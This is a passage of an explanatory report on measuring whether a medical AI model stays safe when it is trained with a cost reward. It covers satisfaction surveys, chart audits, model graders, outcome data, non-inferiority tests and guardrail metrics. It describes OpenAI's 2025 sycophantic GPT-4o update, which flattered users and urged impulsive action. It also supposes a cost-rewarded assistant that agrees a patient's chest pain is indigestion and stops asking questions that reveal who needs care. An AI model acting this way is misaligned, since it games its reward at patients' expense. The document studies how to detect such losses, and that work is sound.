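Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) soon responded with *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the journal that gave several methodological reasons why the finding might be spurious. Evidence on spending is also mixed. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction*, which used later years of the same national survey, found that more satisfied people spent more but also reported better health. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a study by Tsai and colleagues in which major surgery cost Medicare $2,698 less per patient at hospitals with higher satisfaction, mostly because of cheaper care after discharge and fewer readmissions. That study compared hospitals and Fenton's compared individuals, so both results could be right. A well-run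 hospital may please its patients and save money, even if the patients within any hospital who get more of what they ask for are more satisfied and cost more.

Given these findings, the clinic can't treat steady satisfaction as evidence that its cheaper assistant is safe, or a small drop as evidence that it is unsafe. The findings don't show that pleasing patients causes their deaths.

### When users liked a worse model

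User approval misled OpenAI in April 2025. The company released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

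Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test that tracked sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable results, and it relied on the results. It completed the release on Friday, April 25, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the old version on Monday.

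The user test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users favor agreement during training, they will probably do so in the test too, so the test was not a held-out measure. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

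This is OpenAI's own early account, and cutting costs had nothing to do with the update. But a cost reward could push an assistant in the same direction. If a patient suspects that their chest pain is indigestion, agreeing is quick and cheap, and the patient will probably be grateful, so cost per case and satisfaction would both improve.

### Guideline adherence and chart audits

The traditional way to measure guideline adherence is a chart audit. Reviewers take a sample of patients' records, decide which cases the guideline applies to, and look for evidence that the clinician followed it:

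adherence = cases handled as the guideline requires ÷ cases to which the guideline applies

Auditors can check guideline adherence as soon as a visit ends, so the measure reflects changes in care within days. It can also show which step went wrong. Elizabeth McGlynn and colleagues checked care against 439 indicators in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (2003), scoring each recommendation rather than each case as a whole. They found that adults received about 55% of the care recommended for them.

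A guideline covers only part of what clinicians do. Penda put automatic reminders into its record system in 2019 and 2020, and within a year guideline adherence rose from the national level of 40% to over 90%. According to Korom and colleagues, a large quality gap remained in how clinicians took histories, diagnosed patients and managed their care, because the reminders applied only to some common conditions. Care at a clinic with 90% adherence could therefore still get much worse.

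Reviewers can cover more of the work by judging whole visits. Penda now uses AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a serious concern, which the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool. They had 108 physicians review the records of 5,666 visits, without telling them which clinicians had used the tool, and rate the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

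Physicians often disagree about such ratings. For 1,387 visits, two physicians rated the same record. Their scores were within a point of each other 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the category, but on a five-point scale that will often happen by luck. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for luck:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa for whether a visit contained an error ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests. Physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of all visits, so two reviewers would agree about half the time by chance. A kappa of 0.22 means they actually agreed about 61% of the time.

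Disagreement on this scale makes a verdict on a single visit unreliable, but it affects averages less. If reviewers make random mistakes and don't know which group a visit belongs to, their mistakes make a real difference between the groups harder to detect but don't create a false one. A bias that all the reviewers share is more serious, because adding reviewers won't remove it.

### Rubrics and model graders

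A rubric makes ratings more uniform by breaking them into yes-or-no questions. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, does this for medical chatbots. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Chinese, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the maximum possible.

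In an invented example, a patient writes to the clinic about chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the patient to get emergency help, 5 for asking about shortness of breath and 5 for using plain language, and it deducts 8 for suggesting an antacid. An answer that plainly tells the patient to get emergency help, doesn't ask about breathing and suggests an antacid in the meantime scores (10 + 5 − 8) ÷ 20 = 35%. The omitted question lowers the score only because a physician wrote a criterion for it in advance, so an omission that no physician thought of wouldn't lower the score.

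In HealthBench, a language model, GPT-4.1, grades each answer against a set of criteria, and OpenAI checked its grades against those of physicians. Automated grading makes it practical to repeat the test for every new version of an assistant. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people wrote and weighted the criteria without explaining why one matters more than another, and that nothing formally connects the criteria to published evidence. A good score therefore doesn't establish that an answer follows a guideline. *GAPS* proposes a benchmark that generates its criteria automatically from guidelines, which addresses this objection but also carries over any errors in the guidelines.

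Graders can also share a bias with the system they grade. Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, rate the Penda visits using the same instructions as the physicians. The physicians found 12.7% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult, while GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer and o3 found 19.1% fewer. Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law as a possible reason the models found larger reductions. The clinicians had spent weeks writing their notes for a different language model to check, and Penda's managers had told each of them how often they left a red warning unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues.

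The researchers also found that the models agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with each other. On errors in history-taking, kappa was 0.28 between GPT-4.1 and a physician and 0.26 between two physicians. They take this to suggest that models could do more of the grading once physicians have checked a sample. But good agreement on individual visits doesn't rule out a bias toward one group. Because a model is consistent, it can match the typical physician on most visits and still overrate notes written in a particular style.

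### Good records and good care

Even the physicians at Penda saw only the records, and AI Consult changed what clinicians wrote in them. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. A longer note can mean that the examination was more careful or just that the clinician wrote more about it.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, separated the two in a study at a pair of clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with three years of training saw each patient first and wrote a care plan. They then read a language model's comments and revised the plan if they wished. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, then compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians also compared some of the plans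 on paper.

The academic physicians preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, although the health workers had changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Laboratory results did not clearly support the academics' preference either. After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative. But they ordered more unnecessary tests for anemia and urinary infections, and they did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

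The disagreement likely arose because a reviewer who sees only the notes can judge whether a plan is consistent with them, but not whether they describe the patient accurately. The physicians on site may also have been wrong, and the system was a simple prototype.

### When following the guideline is wrong

Some patients are better off when the clinician departs from the guideline. One clinician at Penda complained of getting a red warning for prescribing an injection, even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Tablets are a sensible choice for most patients, but this one couldn't keep them down.

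The problem is worse for people with several illnesses. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (2005), Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied the guideline for each disease to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic lung disease. She would have had to take 12 drugs, costing $406 a month, and follow a complicated routine. Treating one disease could also have made another worse. An assistant that recommended fewer drugs for her might be cheaper and better, but it would score lower on guideline adherence.

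Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object that developers train and test medical language models on guidelines, publications and expert opinion, and hardly ever on records of what happened to real patients after treatment. They argue that guidelines are relatively coarse and often hide both uncertainty and differences between patients, and they want medical AI eventually to help write them. If the guideline is the standard, a system that has found a better treatment scores worse than one that copies the guideline. This problem is less urgent for a clinic watching for quality loss than for a researcher, because a cheaper assistant is more likely to have skipped a step than to have improved on the guideline. Reviewers should still be able to mark a departure from the guideline as justified.

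### Measuring omitted care

Omissions are the main weakness of an adherence score under a cost reward, because leaving something out is the simplest way to cut costs. Suppose 60 of the clinic's patients one month have a warning sign that calls for an urgent examination. The old assistant always asks about the sign, so it finds all 60 patients and refers 54, for an adherence of 90%. The new one asks only half the time, so it finds 30 and refers 28, for an adherence of 93%. Adherence has risen, but the number of patients who don't get an examination they need has also risen, from 6 to 32.

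The adherence formula hides this because the assistant's own questions determine which cases the guideline applies to. A separate measure of omitted care uses everyone who needed the care as the denominator:

omission rate = patients who needed the care and didn't get it ÷ patients who needed it

In the example it rises from 10% to 53%. The difficult part is finding out who needed the care without relying on the system that may have missed them. In Kano, the research staff used their own list of symptoms and offered tests for malaria, anemia and urinary infection whether or not anyone had ordered them. The clinic could similarly have a nurse phone a random sample of patients and ask the full set of questions.

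Audits suggest that omissions are common. McGlynn and colleagues found that patients did not receive recommended care about 46% of the time and received unnecessary, potentially harmful care about 11% of the time. In the Penda trial, about three-quarters of the patients whom clinicians diagnosed with diabetes started treatment. That rate would look reassuring in an audit that began with the diagnosis, but clinicians tested only 166 of the 3,025 patients counted as at risk of diabetes. Not all the others needed a test that day, but any who had diabetes would be missing from an audit of diabetes treatment.

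### Outcomes

Outcome data come from follow-up calls, insurance claims and death registers. They can reveal harm from a cause nobody thought to look for, which guidelines and questionnaires cannot be relied on to do.

Outcomes also take time to appear. If the assistant overlooks an early sign of cancer, the result may not be apparent for years, and by then the clinic will have replaced the assistant several times. The Penda trial followed patients for 14 days, and Agweyu and colleagues admit that this may have been too short.

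Serious outcomes are also rare in ordinary practice. Only 31 of the 9,347 patients in the trial's main analysis died or were admitted to hospital. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in such events would require more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

Outcomes also depend heavily on how ill the patients were to begin with, so researchers use risk adjustment. They estimate from age, diagnoses and other records how many deaths to expect among a given group of patients, and compare that with the number who died:

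adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × average death rate

If a hospital has 60 deaths where the model predicts 50, and the average rate is 10%, its adjusted rate is 12%. The adjustment is only as reliable as the records. If the hospital starts recording more of its patients' diagnoses, the expected number of deaths rises and its adjusted rate falls, though nothing has changed for the patients.

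### Medicare's fixed price per admission

In the 1980s, Medicare in effect ran a national test of rewarding hospitals for cutting costs. Before October 1983, it reimbursed hospitals for what they had spent on each patient. Under the new prospective payment system, it paid a price fixed in advance for each diagnosis, and a hospital that spent less could keep the difference. Critics worried that hospitals would send patients home "quicker and sicker".

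*Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-Based Prospective Payment System* (Kahn et al., 1990) reports mortality results from a RAND study of the records of 14,012 Medicare patients hospitalized for heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a stroke or a hip fracture in either 1981–82 or 1985–86. Between the two periods, hospital stays became 24% shorter. Deaths in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, but that figure is misleading because patients who leave earlier have less time to die in hospital. Deaths within 30 days of admission, adjusted for how sick patients were on arrival, fell from 16.5% to 15.4%. Deaths within 180 days hardly changed, going from 29.6% to 29.0%.

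In *Prospective Payment System and Impairment at Discharge* (1990), Jacqueline Kosecoff and colleagues classed patients as unstable if they had an important clinical problem at discharge, such as fever, chest pain or new confusion. Among patients who went home, the share who were unstable had risen from 10% to 15%. Within 90 days of discharge, 16% of unstable patients died, compared with 10% of stable patients.

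Both results can be true because the extra harm was small compared with the other changes at the time. If 5 more patients in every 100 go home unstable, and instability raises their risk of death by 6 percentage points, that adds 0.3 deaths per 100 patients. This is probably an overestimate, because unstable patients tend to be sicker to begin with. Hospital care was also improving over the same years, which could easily have hidden an increase of that size. The RAND team found that this improvement had begun before the new payment system.

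Judged by mortality alone, the savings would therefore have seemed harmless. Instability at discharge revealed the loss because it was closely related to what hospitals had cut, the last days of the stay. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals under the old payment system, so some of the rise in instability may have had other causes. But general improvements in care should have reduced instability, so the new payment system is the most likely explanation.

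### The dispute over readmission penalties

Shorter stays made readmissions a natural balancing measure. In 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which since October 2012 has cut Medicare payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. A hospital can avoid the penalty by preparing patients better for going home, or by being slower to readmit people who need it. Researchers couldn't tell these apart from readmissions alone, so they looked at deaths, which didn't affect the penalty.

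*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Rishi Wadhera and colleagues, 2018) examined about 8 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. It divided the decade into four equal periods: two before Congress announced the program, one between the announcement and the first penalties, and one after the penalties began. The table shows by how many percentage points the share of patients who died within 30 days of leaving hospital rose from each period to the next.

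| Condition | Before the program | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |

For both conditions, deaths rose faster after the announcement than before it. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were not readmitting patients who needed care. Among heart attack patients, though, deaths fell slightly after the announcement and did not change significantly once the penalties began.

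Other researchers using Medicare's records reached the opposite conclusion. In a 2018 study of deaths during and after hospital stays for the same three conditions, Rohan Khera and colleagues found no evidence that the program had increased deaths. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, concluded the same year that it had not. In 2017, Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues had found that hospitals where readmissions fell most tended to have slightly better trends in deaths after discharge, though the correlation was weak.

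The researchers disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about what would have happened without the program. The death rate after discharge for heart failure was already rising, from 7.4% in 2006 to 9.2% in 2014 according to Khera and colleagues. Wadhera and colleagues compared the rise between one long period and the next, so any acceleration appeared as an effect of the program, whatever caused it. Khera and colleagues checked whether the monthly trend changed when Congress announced the program or when the penalties began. They found no change, but their method could miss harm that built up slowly. The usual solution, difference-in-differences, was hard to apply because almost all general hospitals came under the program at once.

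The death rate also depends on when the count starts. Suppose that of 1,000 patients admitted to hospital, 40 die there and 70 of the 960 who leave die within the next month, a rate of 7.3%. A few years later, 30 die in hospital and 80 of the 970 who leave die within the month, a rate of 8.2%. Deaths after discharge have risen, but the total is still 110. This can happen if more dying patients go home or into hospice care. Deaths in hospital were falling during the years that Wadhera and colleagues studied. When they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead, they found no significant increase for any of the three conditions after the penalties began.

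Risk-adjusted readmission rates can also fall because hospitals record more diagnoses. Around the time of the program, Medicare began to let hospitals list more diagnoses on each claim, which made patients look sicker in the claims data. *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Christopher Ody and colleagues, 2019) attributed about half of the apparent drop in readmissions to this change. Risk-adjusted death rates calculated from claims can be distorted in the same way.

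The evidence for additional deaths is weak overall because it depends on counting deaths from discharge, and a change in where people die alone can distort that count. A small increase is still possible. Claims data do not show whether a patient who died at home chose to be there or could not get a hospital bed, and finding out would require reviewing individual cases.

### Fewer errors and the same outcomes at Penda

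The two Penda studies show how widely process and outcome measures can diverge, even when a tool is meant to improve care rather than cut its cost, as AI Consult was. In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to the physicians who reviewed the records. About 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with 57% without it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

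The median consultation lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the extra time was mostly in visits where the tool raised many points. A manager who rewarded short visits might well have lost some of the improvement, and the patients' answers on the phone would probably not have shown the loss.

The later trial randomized 103 clinicians and used a stricter outcome, treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The direction changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23% of patients in the AI group and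 9% in the control group. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

Reviewers again preferred the records of the assisted clinicians, whose odds of having an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. A research center's news item, NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), reports this result in its title, although the trial's main purpose was to test whether the tool reduced treatment failure.

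Errors may have fallen without a measured improvement in outcomes for several possible reasons. Most illnesses in primary care get better even with the wrong treatment, so an error often has no lasting effect. The reviewers may also have been rewarding better notes, as in Kano. Or patients may have benefited too little for the trial to detect, since the researchers had planned it to find a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

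Patients in the trial's AI group also spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics, while running the language model cost $0.04 per patient. The trial did not establish that the tool cuts costs without harming anyone. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a visible difference as proof of equal safety. They had not set a limit in advance for how much worse the outcomes could be.

The table compares the three measures, using the clinic's assistant for the last row.

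| | Satisfaction | Guideline adherence | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | The patient's opinion of the service | Whether the recorded care followed the guideline | What happened to the patient |
| How it is collected | Surveys, phone calls, feedback buttons | Chart audits, or rubrics applied by physicians or a model | Follow-up calls, insurance claims, death registers |
| How soon it responds | Seconds to weeks | Days | Days to years |
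| What it misses | Errors that patients can't see | Needs that nobody recorded, and anything the guideline doesn't cover | Small or rare harms, and harms that appear after follow-up ends |
| Cost cutting it would fail to catch | The assistant saves time by agreeing with patients and reassuring them | The assistant stops asking the questions that reveal who needs care | The assistant causes a few more deaths while care in general is improving |

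## Testing whether quality has been preserved

The clinic's adherence was 92% before the cost reward and 90.5% after it. Its managers need to know whether this gap could be due to chance, and whether the true loss could be larger than they are willing to accept. People often answer only the first question. They test whether the difference is statistically significant, find that it isn't, and conclude that quality has held.

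### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large, by convention less than 5% of the time. A difference can miss that standard because nothing changed, or because the test was too small to detect the change. Suppose the new assistant's true rate of following the guideline is 89%, the old one's is 92%, and the clinic reviews 500 messages from each. The clinic will find a significant difference only about 37% of the time, or about 13% of the time if the true loss is 1.5 points instead of 3. A manager who wants the cheaper assistant to pass therefore has a reason to keep the test small.

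A confidence interval is more informative. It gives a range of values for the true change, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For two separate samples of messages, it is:

interval = (new − baseline) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two assistants' adherence rates, written as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of messages reviewed.

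### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new system is worse by at least a certain amount and requiring evidence against that. This amount, the non-inferiority margin, is the largest quality loss that would still be acceptable, and the people running the test set it beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) sets out the method for drug makers. The clinic's new assistant passes if the whole confidence interval for the change in quality lies above minus the margin.

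Suppose the clinic chooses a margin of 3 points and then observes a loss of 1.5 points. Whether it can conclude that the true loss is below 3 points depends on how many messages it reviewed.

| Messages per assistant | 95% interval for the change, in points | Significant loss? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −5.0 to +2.0 | No | No |
| 2,000 | −3.25 to +0.25 | No | No |
| 5,000 | −2.6 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

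With 2,000 messages per assistant, the data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a loss of more than 3 points, so the clinic has not shown that quality fell or that it was preserved, and it needs more data. With 5,000 messages per assistant, the new assistant is almost certainly worse, but almost certainly by less than 3 points.

A system can be significantly worse and still pass, because "non-inferior" means only that the loss is smaller than the margin. The FDA includes this case among the possible results of a drug trial. A new drug can also do as well as the old one in a small trial and still fail because the confidence interval is too wide.

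The clinic can work out in advance how many messages it needs. The power of a test is the chance that it passes a system whose true quality loss is within the margin, and 80% is a usual target. Reaching that target takes about 1,300 messages per assistant if the new assistant is as good as the old one. If it is 1.5 points worse, the clinic needs about 5,600 per assistant, because the true loss is then much closer to the margin.

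### Justifying the margin

The result depends on the margin, so someone has to justify it. The FDA does this in two steps, which it illustrates with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The trial compared reteplase with an older drug, streptokinase. Earlier trials had shown that streptokinase reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1. The FDA first took the cautious figure of 2.1 points as the whole benefit of streptokinase. It then judged, on clinical grounds, that a new drug had to keep at least half of this benefit, so the margin was 1.05 points. The trial ruled out an increase in deaths larger than this relative to streptokinase, and the FDA approved reteplase.

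The clinic's first step is to work out how much better the old assistant was than a much cheaper alternative. If a web page of standard advice would have satisfied the guideline for 88% of messages, the assistant adds only 4 points, and a margin of 3 points would allow the clinic to lose three-quarters of that benefit.

The second step is to decide how much loss is tolerable, which is easier to judge in numbers of cases than in percentage points. If the clinic handles 100,000 messages a year, a loss of 3 points means 3,000 more departures from the guideline. Saving $10 a message would save the clinic $1 million a year, or about $333 for each additional departure. Whether that is reasonable depends on how serious the departures are. The same margin would let departures rise from 8% of messages to 11%, a relative increase of more than a third. If the clinic allowed departures to rise by only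 a fifth, the limit would be 9.6%, and even the test with 5,000 messages per assistant would fail.

The FDA accepts that a larger margin may be justified if a drug has another important advantage, such as greater safety. A safer drug benefits the same patient who gives up some effectiveness. If a clinic makes the same argument for lower cost, the savings may go to someone else.

EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, also requires researchers to write the margin into the trial's protocol and justify it on both clinical and statistical grounds. It says no single rule can cover every clinical situation. The later Penda trial shows why the margin should be set in advance. Its researchers set none, and now that the interval is known, anyone could choose a margin just wide enough for the trial to pass.

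### Matched comparisons

The clinic can get the same precision from far fewer messages if both assistants answer the same ones. With separate samples, one assistant may happen to receive harder messages, and the confidence interval has to allow for that. In a matched comparison, the estimated change depends only on the messages that one assistant handles correctly and the other doesn't.

Suppose both assistants answer the same 2,000 messages, with these results:

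| | New assistant follows the guideline | New assistant departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant follows the guideline | 1,770 | 70 |
| Old assistant departs from it | 40 | 120 |

The old assistant follows the guideline in 1,840 cases (92%) and the new one in 1,810 (90.5%). The new assistant lost 70 cases and gained 40, a net loss of 30, or 1.5 points. The uncertainty depends on how often the two disagree:

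variance of the change = [share lost + share gained − (share lost − share gained)²] ÷ number of messages

With 3.5% lost and 2% gained, the interval runs from about −2.5 to −0.5 points. That is slightly narrower than the interval from 5,000 separate messages per assistant, and reviewers judge 4,000 replies instead of 10,000. The advantage arises because the two assistants usually succeed and fail on the same messages. It would almost disappear if they disagreed on 15% of messages instead of 5.5%.

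In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to language models at Amazon. They compared several models with cheaper versions that store some numbers at lower precision. If a cheaper version is as good as the original, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so losses that clearly outnumber gains are evidence that it got worse. The calculation is a version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

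One version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that was cheaper to run scored 0.79 points lower than the original on about 25,000 questions. Treating the two scores as separate samples would give a confidence interval for the difference of about −1.65 to +0.07, so the loss would not be statistically significant. Comparing the two models question by question narrows the interval to about −1.16 to −0.42, which makes the loss significant.

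Kübler and colleagues test only whether a model got worse, but their standard errors also allow a non-inferiority test, which checks whether any loss is smaller than a chosen margin. A lower-cost version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 lost 0.29 points, with an interval from about −0.56 to −0.02. Their test flagged it as significantly worse, but it would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point, chosen here for illustration.

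The same study also found that disagreements with the original model are not, by themselves, evidence of a loss. Rerunning the original 8-billion-parameter model changed its result on 1.3% of the questions because of small rounding differences in the computation. Two cheaper versions each disagreed with the original on about 9% of questions, but only one was measurably worse.

Questions whose results never switch between right and wrong make a test longer without adding information. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on a test of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. Leaving those out nearly halved the test and kept about 86% of the disagreements between the original and one cheaper version. The clinic could similarly save reviewers' time by leaving out routine prescription renewals.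 However, the same loss would then be a larger percentage of the remaining messages, so a margin of 3 percentage points set for all messages would no longer apply directly.

Replaying stored messages works well for matched comparisons of single replies. It works less well for conversations, because a patient's second message responds to the old assistant's first reply. It cannot measure outcomes, since a patient can act on only one assistant's advice. To compare outcomes, the clinic would have to assign patients at random to one assistant or the other, which requires a larger sample because the groups are separate.

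### Checking that the test can detect a loss

Careless work can make a worse system pass a non-inferiority test, whereas in most experiments it makes an effect harder to show. The FDA warns that poor measurement, patients who don't take their assigned drug and incomplete follow-up all tend to shrink the difference between treatments, and a smaller difference makes a pass more likely.

Suppose the new assistant's true loss is 3.5 points, so it should fail, but the clinic's reviewers misjudge 10% of replies at random. The expected difference shrinks by a fifth, to 2.8 points, which is within the margin, so the assistant will usually pass a large enough test. Reviewing more messages makes this error more likely, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. The physicians who reviewed records at Penda disagreed often enough to make this a realistic concern.

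Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a real difference. Drug trials without a placebo group have to infer it from earlier trials. The clinic can check it directly by including an assistant it knows to be worse.

The draft paper *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) includes checks of this kind in a test of cheaper ways to run a 7-billion-parameter language model. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 7, and Kaplan decided in advance to treat an average change within 0.3 points in either direction as equivalent. He ran the original model twice on each of 220 prompts. The average difference between the two runs should be zero, and the test gave −0.05 (interval −0.18 to +0.08). He also included two versions that skip nearly half the model's layers and had lost 0.59 and 1.05 points in an earlier experiment. The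 test detected both losses, though they were larger this time (1.07 and 1.67 points).

Another check used a method that in theory speeds up a model without changing the quality of its output. During development, the check revealed two faults in Kaplan's setup that would otherwise have looked like quality losses.

These checks also showed that more of the noise came from variation in the answers than from the rating model. Scores typically varied by about 0.26 points when the rating model judged the same answer twice, and by 0.94 when the original model wrote a new answer to the same prompt. For a test like Kaplan's, adding prompts would therefore help more than improving the rating model.

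### Several measures at once

The clinic may want to make sure that three quality measures don't get worse: guideline adherence, the share of patients who write again about the same complaint, and the share who end up in an emergency department. Running several tests can increase the chance of a false positive, but whether it does here depends on what the clinic does with the results.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, work out how to test this at Spotify, the music-streaming company. In an A/B test, a company tries a change on a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. If the change is meant to increase music listening, the success metric might be minutes of music played. Minutes of podcasts played might be a guardrail metric, which must not fall by more than a set margin.

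If the new assistant has to pass every guardrail, the clinic needs no correction for false passes. If adherence has fallen by more than 3 points, the assistant can be approved only if the adherence test passes it by mistake, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Adding two more tests can only make approval harder. But if a single good result is enough, three independent tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false positive, have about a 7% chance of producing at least one. A clinic that tests many candidate assistants and buys any that passes has a similar problem.

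Requiring every measure to pass lowers the test's power. If each of three independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a good assistant, all three will pass it only 51% of the time (0.8³). With ten tests, the chance falls below 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable failure rate among the tests. To keep an overall power of 80% with three measures, each test needs a power of 1 − 0.2/3, or about 93%, which takes roughly 50% more messages. The correction also works if the measures are related, as the clinic's probably are, but it then requires more data than necessary. This is another reason to choose a few good measures instead of every measure available.

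Spotify's full rule has two further conditions. A change must not be significantly worse on any measure, and checks on the experiment itself must find no fault, such as the wrong proportion of users in each group. The clinic's test with 5,000 messages per assistant would probably fail the first condition, because the loss is significant even though it is within the margin. With enough data, any real loss becomes significant, however small. This condition makes sense for a company that doesn't expect the guardrail to fall at all. A clinic that has accepted a loss of up to 3 points should leave it out, or a large test will lead it to reject an assistant whose loss is within the margin.

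Many teams use only the weaker kind of guardrail, which blocks a change if there is evidence of harm. Schultzberg writes in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* that Spotify lets new teams start this way because choosing a margin is difficult, and that almost all of them move to non-inferiority tests within a year. He thinks the main benefit is that teams have to state how much of one measure they would give up for another. In the article, which promotes Spotify's testing platform, he reports that guardrails trigger rollbacks in 42% of the company's experiments, but not how many of those were false alarms.

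### Losses hidden in the average

A new assistant can pass even a well-run test while being much worse for some patients. Suppose the old assistant followed the guideline in 85% of messages from the most complex tenth of patients, and the new one does so in 70%, with no change for anyone else. The average loss is a tenth of 15 percentage points, or 1.5 points. With 5,000 messages per assistant, the clinic would approve the new assistant.

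The remedy is to test important groups separately, but this takes a lot of data. A random sample of 5,000 messages contains about 500 from the most complex tenth. That is enough to detect a 15-point loss in adherence, since the interval would run from about −20 to −10, but not enough to show that any loss is within a 3-point margin. Even if adherence had not changed, the interval would extend more than 4 points in each direction. The clinic could review more messages from complex patients, justify a wider margin for them, or admit that it doesn't know whether quality has been preserved for this group.

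Kaplan found losses of this kind in language models. A version of the model with weights stored in 3 bits instead of 16 lost 0.70 points on average, with a loss of 0.09 on arithmetic word problems and 1.11 on a set of harder mathematics and programming problems. One of the layer-skipping versions lost 0.69 points on English prose and 2.54 on the hard set. It solved 6 of the 27 hard mathematics problems, compared with 19 for the original.

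A finding of "no significant difference" is also most easily mistaken for proof of equal quality when it concerns a single group. Kaplan's 4-bit version was equivalent to the original across the 220 prompts as a whole, but the test did not show equivalence on the 40 Chinese prompts. The estimated loss there was 0.16 points, and the interval for the difference, −0.42 to +0.10, includes losses of more than 0.3 points. Kaplan's own table leaves the Chinese result undetermined, yet he concludes that the 4-bit version was indistinguishable from the original to within 0.3 points in every type of task.

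Kübler and colleagues test the largest drop on any one set of questions, adjusting for the number of sets. For one cheap version of the 8-billion-parameter model, the overall loss of 0.11 points was not statistically significant, but the largest drop on a single set was. That drop may still be due to chance, because they ran three tests on each of 17 versions, but it would justify checking that set again with new data.

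### Losses that build up over releases

A vendor may update the clinic's assistant several times a year. Suppose each release scores 1.5 points lower than the one before, and the clinic compares it only with that predecessor. Every release can pass with a margin of 3 points. After five releases, adherence has fallen 7.5 points, from 92% to 84.5%, without anyone approving a loss that large. Makers of medical devices face the same risk with successive versions of a device, and MedDeviceGuide, an industry site, calls it biocreep.

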